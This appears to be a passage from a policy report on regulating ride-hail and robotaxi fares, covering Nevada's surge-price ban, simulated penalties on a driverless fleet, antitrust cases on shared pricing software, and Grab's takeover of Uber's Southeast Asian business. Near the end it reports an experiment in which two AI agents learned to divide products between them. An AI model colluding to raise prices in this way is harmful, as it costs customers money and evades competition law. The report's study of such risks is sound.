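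Quotes that riders turned down matter as much as completed trips, but the public trip records for New York and Chicago leave them out.

Poor records have already held back simpler tests. The OECD names the availability and quality of data as one of the main obstacles to regular screening, and reports that scattered data hampered a British cartel-screening tool. In a small town with two ride-hail platforms, the same driver can wait for trips on both apps at once. Each company would report an idle car, and an auditor who added the reports together would count one car twice. That could make a real shortage look like collusion, so the companies' records would have to let the auditor match drivers across the two platforms.

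## Rules and enforcement: price caps, service duties and competition law

Governments can regulate fares and service directly, without having to prove that anyone colluded or overcharged. They can also let operators decide both and prosecute those that break competition law.

### Nevada's ban on surge pricing

Nevada banned surge pricing in March 2020, when it declared a public health emergency. The ban probably made little difference at first because few people were travelling. But the Associated Press article *Sisolak lifts ban on ride-share surge pricing* reports that peak waits rose by 225 percent from March 2021, with some riders waiting as long as 30 minutes. Uber said the ban had cut drivers' earnings and caused a driver shortage. The governor lifted the ban later that year.

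In *Price Caps on Platforms using Dynamic Pricing*, Bibler and Tremblay (2026) used riders' receipts to compare later changes in fares and ride numbers in Nevada with those in other states. Fares in Nevada rose by 11 to 17 percent, and the number of rides by 13 to 16 percent.

In Bibler and Tremblay's model, a cap can either help or hurt. A platform with market power charges more and serves fewer riders than it would under competition. A cap a little below the platform's chosen fare limits the markup, and rides increase. A much lower cap also causes drivers to leave, and rides fall. A cap does harm if it lowers both fares and rides, as Nevada's did. Bibler and Tremblay estimate that ending Nevada's cap was worth up to $145,000 to $180,000 a day, an increase of 12 to 19 percent.

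The pandemic was easing when the ban ended, so some of the extra rides might have come anyway. Carballa-Smichowski (2026), in *Price Caps on Platforms Using Dynamic Pricing*, a conference response to the study, praises its method of controlling for pandemic restrictions. However, Carballa-Smichowski objects that the calculation of benefits leaves out waiting times and the use of several apps, and does not clearly define whose benefit it counts. Ending the ban probably shortened waits, so leaving them out is more likely to understate the gain than to exaggerate it.

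Bibler and Tremblay calculate that limiting the platforms' commission to 15 percent, as some places do for food delivery, would have been better than either the ban or free pricing. It would have raised the total benefit by 31 percent compared with the ban. Fisher (2025) also favours commission caps, based on a separate model of Uber. Fisher estimates that Uber's power over drivers lowers their earnings by 15 percent, and finds that minimum pay for the time drivers spend on trips would probably harm them.

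A commission cap does not help riders who book a robotaxi in the operator's own app, because there is no driver to share the fare with. Even for rides with human drivers, a 15 percent cap would probably be unworkable if "commission" included insurance.

Indonesia set a minimum fare instead of a cap. Nakamura and Siregar (2023), in *Distributional and Productivity Implications of Regulating Casual Labor*, found that it raised the average price of a trip, with no significant change in the number of trips or in drivers' earnings.

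### A fare cap in a small town

A regulator has to choose a cap before it can see the effect. A wrong guess can do a lot of harm, as the invented rural example shows. The car costs the operator $100 a day plus $6.60 a trip, riders have no bus or car of their own, and the operator's most profitable fare is $39.60.

The table compares two assumptions about riders. In the first, the elasticity stays at 1.2, so lower fares attract many more trips. In the second, riders in the village take at most four trips a day at any fare.

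| Fare cap | Trips a day, if lower fares attract riders | Operator's daily profit | Operator's daily profit, if trips stay at four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($39.60) | 4 | $32 | $32 |
| $31.60 | 5.2 | $31 | $0 |
| $20.00 | 9.1 | $22 | −$46 |
| $13.50 | 14.6 | about $0 | −$72 |
| $10.00 | 20.9 | −$29 | −$86 |

Under the first assumption, a $20 cap more than doubles the number of trips and leaves the operator a profit, but under the second, the town loses its only car. A cautious regulator could test which assumption is right by setting the cap near $31.60, counting trips for a season, and lowering the cap only if more people travelled.

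Nevada's experience is a poor guide to driverless fleets. A price cap would not shrink them overnight, as it does on a ride-hail platform, because they have no drivers to log off when fares fall. The operator could still move its cars to a city, which in a small town might take a single company decision.

Nevada still bans surge pricing during declared emergencies. In August 2026, when fires threatened Washoe County, the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Rideshare Surge Pricing Prohibited During Governor's Declared State of Emergency* (2026) reminded companies that they could charge no more than their base fare until the emergency ended. (Associated Press had reported in 2021 that future bans would last only 30 days.)

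The authority asks riders to send screenshots of fares that look too high, but riders can't tell how much of an upfront fare is surge. According to the Nevada Legislature, the same chapter of state law covers driverless-car providers affiliated with ride-hail platforms, but it is unclear whether the surge ban applies to a robotaxi company with its own app.

### Penalties on a simulated fleet

A regulator can also let the operator set its own fares but penalise high ones. *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a single simulated fleet of 850 driverless cars in southern Manhattan. The simulation covers 12 regions from 3 to 9 p.m. and uses taxi records from one day in 2013. Software sets the fares and moves the empty cars to maximise profit after penalties, and travellers choose between the robotaxi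 and public transport.

The operator paid a penalty whenever it quoted more than 120 percent of the historical taxi fare. At the highest penalty rate, a quote of 130 percent cost it $1, whether or not the traveller accepted.

| Penalty rate | Travellers quoted an excessive fare | Riders served | Riders who gave up waiting | Operator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 16,157 | 309 | $129,500 |
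| $1 | 17% | 16,374 | 379 | $128,700 |
| $5 | 6% | 16,652 | 601 | $127,000 |
| $10 | 1% | 16,609 | 667 | $126,500 |

At the highest rate, the operator paid only $28 in penalties over the six hours, because it avoided fares that would have triggered them. Its profit fell by 2.3 percent. Travellers gained the equivalent of about $6,700, or roughly 30 cents each.

Some regions were worse off after 7 p.m., when almost all the cars were busy. Lower fares attracted more travellers than the fleet could carry, and the number who gave up waiting more than doubled. In the afternoon, when most cars were idle, travellers mostly paid less without waiting longer.

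The software also cut fares that were already below the limit, which the penalty gave it no reason to do. Kügler and colleagues suspect that heavy penalties early in training made it too cautious. At the two lower rates, a program trained without penalties earned slightly more than one trained with them, so a real operator might respond less than the simulated one.

### Service duties without spare cars

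Kügler and colleagues also tested penalties for poor service. The operator had to carry at least 60 percent of all travellers in each region. Because this target counts all travellers, not just those who chose a robotaxi, the operator cannot meet it by pricing people out.

A program acting as the regulator could raise or lower the penalty for each region every hour. Its score fell when service was short and when it set high penalties, since the aim was to get good service with the lowest penalties possible. The adjustable penalty improved this score by up to 15.6 percent compared with a fixed penalty of the same average size. That figure is for the combined score, not service alone, and comes from the balance between the two aims that most favoured the adjustable penalty. When the score put the most weight on keeping penalties low, having no penalty did best. When it put the least weight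 on this, the maximum fixed penalty did slightly better than the adjustable one.

Service improved only modestly. Without penalties, regions spent 26 percent of the time below the target. The adjustable penalty that produced the 15.6 percent improvement reduced this to 19 percent, and the strictest one to 16 percent. With a larger fleet of 1,250 cars and about the same average penalty, the share fell to 9 percent.

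Penalties could not end the evening shortfalls because there were no idle cars to move. The regulator program learned to lower its penalties at those hours because they achieved little. Service improved in two southern regions and got worse in a neighbouring one.

A rural county with only one car has this problem all day, because sending the car to one village takes it away from another. Even if the car is idle for most of the day, no penalty can make it available in two places at once. A real operator can also remove cars or close its service, which the simulated operator can't do.

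In the rural example with more price-sensitive riders, the car loses $73.60 a day even at the operator's best fare, $13.20. A duty to serve the town would therefore lead the operator to leave unless someone else covered the loss. The town could pay, as Innisfil does, or a licence for a profitable city could require service in the surrounding area. If a licence required one such rural car for every 20 city cars, each making 25 trips a day, the loss would add about 15 cents to the cost of each city trip.

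City riders would pay for a service they don't use, and a competitor without the same duty could undercut the operator. The duty would therefore have to apply to every company in the city. The 15 cents also excludes the cost of local staff and of mapping rural roads.

A rural duty would also need a different measure of service. Regulators can't count everyone in a county who would have liked a ride, and a target of 60 percent of all travel makes no sense where most people drive. With four requests a day, missing two by chance halves the share served that day. It would be more sensible to measure the share of requests served within a promised time each month, and to limit fares so that the operator can't discourage requests by raising prices.

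### American courts and shared software

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so plaintiffs without direct proof of one have to show parallel behaviour and what courts call plus factors, such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational for a competing firm, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. The Third Circuit explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) that motive and irrational conduct are weaker evidence when there are few sellers, because tacit collusion could also explain them.

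In the American case *Meyer v. Kalanick*, a rider argued in 2015 that Uber's pricing was a price-fixing agreement. Uber treats its drivers as independent businesses, and independent businesses normally break the law if they agree on a price. The rider claimed that each driver joined such an agreement by accepting Uber's fares, and that Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, organised it. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to dismiss the case in 2016. A higher court then held that the rider had accepted Uber's arbitration clause, and the arbitrator ruled for Uber in 2020, so the case set no precedent on the rider's theory.

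The theory does not apply to Waymo's own app, because a company that owns all its cars has no one to conspire with. It could apply again if Uber sets fares for several fleets that would otherwise compete.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests of Las Vegas hotels claimed that the hotels had conspired with each other and that each hotel's licence with Cendyn, a hotel-pricing software company, restrained trade. The trial court rejected both claims. The guests appealed only the second, which the Ninth Circuit rejected in August 2025 (Inside Class Actions, *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims*, 2025). Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) interprets the decision to mean that rivals may each choose similar pricing tools without breaking the law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns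 Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

In July 2026, the Third Circuit allowed a similar claim by guests against casino hotels in Atlantic City to proceed. The guests allege that the hotels fed live, private data on prices and occupancy into the software, which used all the hotels' data to recommend rates for each one. They also allege that the hotels accepted 90 percent of the recommendations and that the software company scored them on how often they overrode it. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. Casino hotels have an unusually strong reason to cut rates when rooms are empty, because they also earn money from guests who gamble.

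The court had to accept these allegations at this stage, and the guests still have to prove them. Crowell & Moring's *Room Rate Roulette* (2026) describes the two rulings as an arguable split between the courts. The disagreement may be narrower than it looks, because the Ninth Circuit was not asked to rule on the conspiracy theory. It also noted that its analysis might change if the software had shared hotels' confidential information with other hotels.

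A platform that priced rides for several robotaxi fleets would look more like the arrangement alleged in Atlantic City. It would have data on each fleet's bookings and idle cars, set every fare, and perhaps allow no override. But it would have a better justification than the hotels for collecting this data, because it needs to know where all the cars are to send the closest one.

The federal settlement with RealPage, the rental-software company, suggests one way to separate legitimate from harmful uses of shared data. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes a ban on using rivals' sensitive information to set rents. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that private data used to train the software must be at least 12 months old, and that the models may not estimate effects for areas smaller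 than a state. ProPublica reports that RealPage must also remove or redesign features that restrict rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor.

MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in May, and the Justice Department described the judgment as entered in a filing from July. The government was still settling with landlords in September, when it proposed terms for Pinnacle.

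Year-old data would be no use for pricing a Friday-night ride. A rule could instead let a platform use every fleet's live locations to dispatch cars but require each fleet to set its own fares from its own data. That would preserve most of the benefit of pooling cars without letting one program control every price.

### State laws on algorithms and disclosure

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and forbids coercing others into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. To meet the definition, an algorithm must have at least two users and use competitors' data. According to Troutman's *Algorithmic Accountability*, the definition also covers recommendations on service levels, availability and output. If two fleets shared a program that recommended keeping cars in the depot,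 the law could therefore apply even if the program did not recommend fares.

California's law on common pricing algorithms probably does not cover two operators that use separate programs. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* argues that the law may not widen the range of violations at all, since it still requires conspiracy or coercion. Its change to court procedure may matter more. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that a complaint no longer has to include facts tending to rule out independent action, so more cases should reach the stage where plaintiffs can examine the software.

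New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires a company that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to say so next to the price. The law took effect in November 2025, after Judge Rakoff dismissed a retail association's challenge. It exempts location data that a ride-hail company uses only to calculate a fare from the trip's mileage and duration. A discount based on a rider's past behaviour seems to fall outside that exemption.

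The notice does not tell riders whether their data raised or lowered the fare, or by how much. It also does not apply to a fare that is high for everyone on a route without a bus, which is the more likely problem in a thin market.

*LB771* (2026), a Nebraska bill on ride-hail rates, requires companies to file the rates they use, including any dynamic pricing, to charge those rates, and to show riders clearly when dynamic pricing applies. A company can easily file a rate card, but it is not obvious what it would file for upfront fares that software calculates for each route. If the filings are public, they could also help competitors follow each other's fares, as a published formula does in Las Vegas.

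### Europe and Britain

European Union law forbids agreements and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination that can include contacts through a shared system. In 2016, the EU's highest court held that travel agencies using Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system, could be liable if they knew of a message limiting discounts and did not distance themselves from it. Firms may still observe their rivals and adapt to them independently.

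In June 2018, Luxembourg's competition authority ruled on Webtaxi, a booking app whose algorithm set one fare for taxi companies that otherwise competed. The authority found that this was price-fixing but exempted the arrangement. The app sent the closest car, which reduced empty driving and waiting, and the authority accepted that passengers shared the benefit through lower fares. It also counted competition from taxis outside the system in Webtaxi's favour.

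The decision recognises the advantage of a shared pool, which also makes a single app attractive in a small town. It offers weaker support for an app that includes every car in the area, because EU law exempts an agreement only if it does not eliminate competition, and a town's only ride service would have difficulty meeting that condition.

Britain has similar prohibitions. In 2016, its competition authority fined an Amazon poster seller that had agreed with a rival that neither would undercut the other, and had used repricing software to carry out the deal. People made that agreement, so the case offers little guidance on software that learns by itself.

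A lone operator faces more legal risk in Europe than in the United States. American courts allow a company that gained its monopoly lawfully to charge monopoly prices. EU and British law forbid a dominant company from imposing unfair prices, and courts judge fairness partly by comparing price with cost. Authorities seldom bring such cases, and the best-known British cases concern medicines whose prices rose more than tenfold. In the rural example, the monopoly fare of $39.60 is only 25 percent above the break-even fare of $31.60, so an authority would probably not pursue it, even though riders might be better served at half the price.

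The European Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act. Carballa-Smichowski noted in April 2026 that the Act was to regulate dynamic pricing but that the Commission had not yet decided how.

### Who answers for software that learns high prices?

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm like an employee under the company's control, so a company can't escape liability under EU competition law by saying that the program chose the price.

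Two employees at rival companies who separately decided not to undercut each other would break no law in the EU or the United States. Nobody is probably liable, then, when independent pricing algorithms learn to do the same without contact, common data or a shared vendor.

Regulators might close this gap by testing the software itself, as Sethi proposes, or by requiring companies to pass the regret audit, but in a thin market either rule might punish innocent companies.

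American law may offer a narrower route. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, but in the 1984 *Ethyl* case a federal appeals court required at least evidence of anticompetitive intent or the absence of an independent business reason. A company's instructions to a language model could provide evidence of intent.

Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, propose that companies disclose the instructions they give AI agents and test different wordings before using them. In their experiment, two Gemini agents had divided two products between them after two rounds when their prompts stressed efficiency, but had only partly done so after five when the prompts stressed beating the competitor. Jain and Kiran describe only one ten-round run of each prompt, which is slight evidence for the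 effect of any particular wording. Disclosure is also of limited use because a prompt that leads to high prices can look like ordinary business advice.

Authorities can intervene earlier through merger control. They can block a merger, or attach conditions to it, if it would help the remaining companies coordinate or would make one of them dominant. They don't have to show that anyone has broken the law.

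### Grab and Uber

In March 2018, Uber sold its Southeast Asian business to Grab, the region's largest ride-hail platform, for a 27.5 percent stake in the company. Riders in several countries lost their main alternative almost immediately. Singapore and the Philippines later supervised Grab's fares.

Singapore's competition authority ordered Uber and Grab to keep their existing pricing while it investigated Uber's sale of its Southeast Asian business to Grab. In September 2018, it concluded that the sale had substantially reduced competition and left Grab with about 80 percent of the market. Fares, net of promotions, had risen by 10 to 15 percent. The authority fined the two companies about S$13 million in total, told Grab to keep its earlier pricing algorithm and driver commission, and ended the exclusive arrangements that tied drivers and taxi companies to Grab. It did not reverse the sale.

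The authority was right to measure fares after promotions, because a platform can keep its pricing formula and still charge riders more by cutting discounts. But the two platforms had spent heavily on discounts while competing for customers, and some of the discounted fares may have been below cost. The rise of 10 to 15 percent therefore shows the effect of losing a rival, but not that the new fares were exploitative. The authority would lift its conditions once a new competitor had held a sufficient share of rides for long enough, which is a sensible way to end fare supervision.

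The Philippine commission approved the deal in August 2018 based on Grab's promises to limit how far its average fares could move from a benchmark, show riders how it had calculated each fare, raise its ride acceptance rate, lower its cancellation rate, and let drivers work for competitors. An independent trustee monitored compliance.

Enforcement was slow from the start. In October 2018, the commission fined Grab 12 million pesos and Uber 4 million for breaking its orders during the review. In early 2019, it fined Grab another 6.5 million because the trip data Grab submitted was too poor to check the fares. The commission did not announce penalties for the first three quarters of supervision until November 2019. They totaled 23.45 million pesos, including 5.05 million for Grab to return to riders. The next month, it ordered Grab to refund another 14.15 million.

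The two refunds totalled only about US$380,000 and came after the first year of supervision had ended. In 2022, the commission fined Grab again because much of the refund money had still not reached riders. Penalties of this size may have done little to deter Grab, although nobody knows what it would have charged without them.

The Philippine case suggests two precautions for regulators in a town with one robotaxi operator. They need to check fares on individual routes, because a limit on average fares lets the operator charge captive riders more as long as it charges others less. They also need to agree on the format of the trip records, and test them, before approving fares, because a penalty for poor data a year later does not recover the missing evidence.

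### The trip records that regulators already have

New York City publishes monthly records of Uber and Lyft trips, which include each trip's request and pickup times, pickup and dropoff zones, distance, rider fare and driver pay. An auditor can use these to calculate a company's share of the fare or compare fares on similar routes. No company seems to be selling driverless rides in the city yet, so the records contain no robotaxi fares.

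Chicago's public records are less precise because the city rounds fares to the nearest $2.50 and times to the nearest 15 minutes to protect riders' privacy. The records can track average fares over several years, but the rounding could hide a 10 percent rise on a typical short trip, and they can't show whether one company's price followed another's within minutes. Chicago also has no paid robotaxi service for the records to cover.

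California is the most useful of the three for both robotaxis and rural areas. Its Public Utilities Commission licenses ride-hail platforms and paid driverless services statewide. It collects annual reports from the platforms and more frequent reports from robotaxi operators on trips, miles and pickup locations. The platforms have resisted releasing parts of their reports, and the public versions leave out some details.

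The published robotaxi reports do not seem to include the fare for each trip. Researchers can use them to study where Waymo's cars go in San Francisco, but have to rely on Obi's quotes to learn what a ride costs. The commission could add the quoted fare, the discount and the final price to the reports it already requires.
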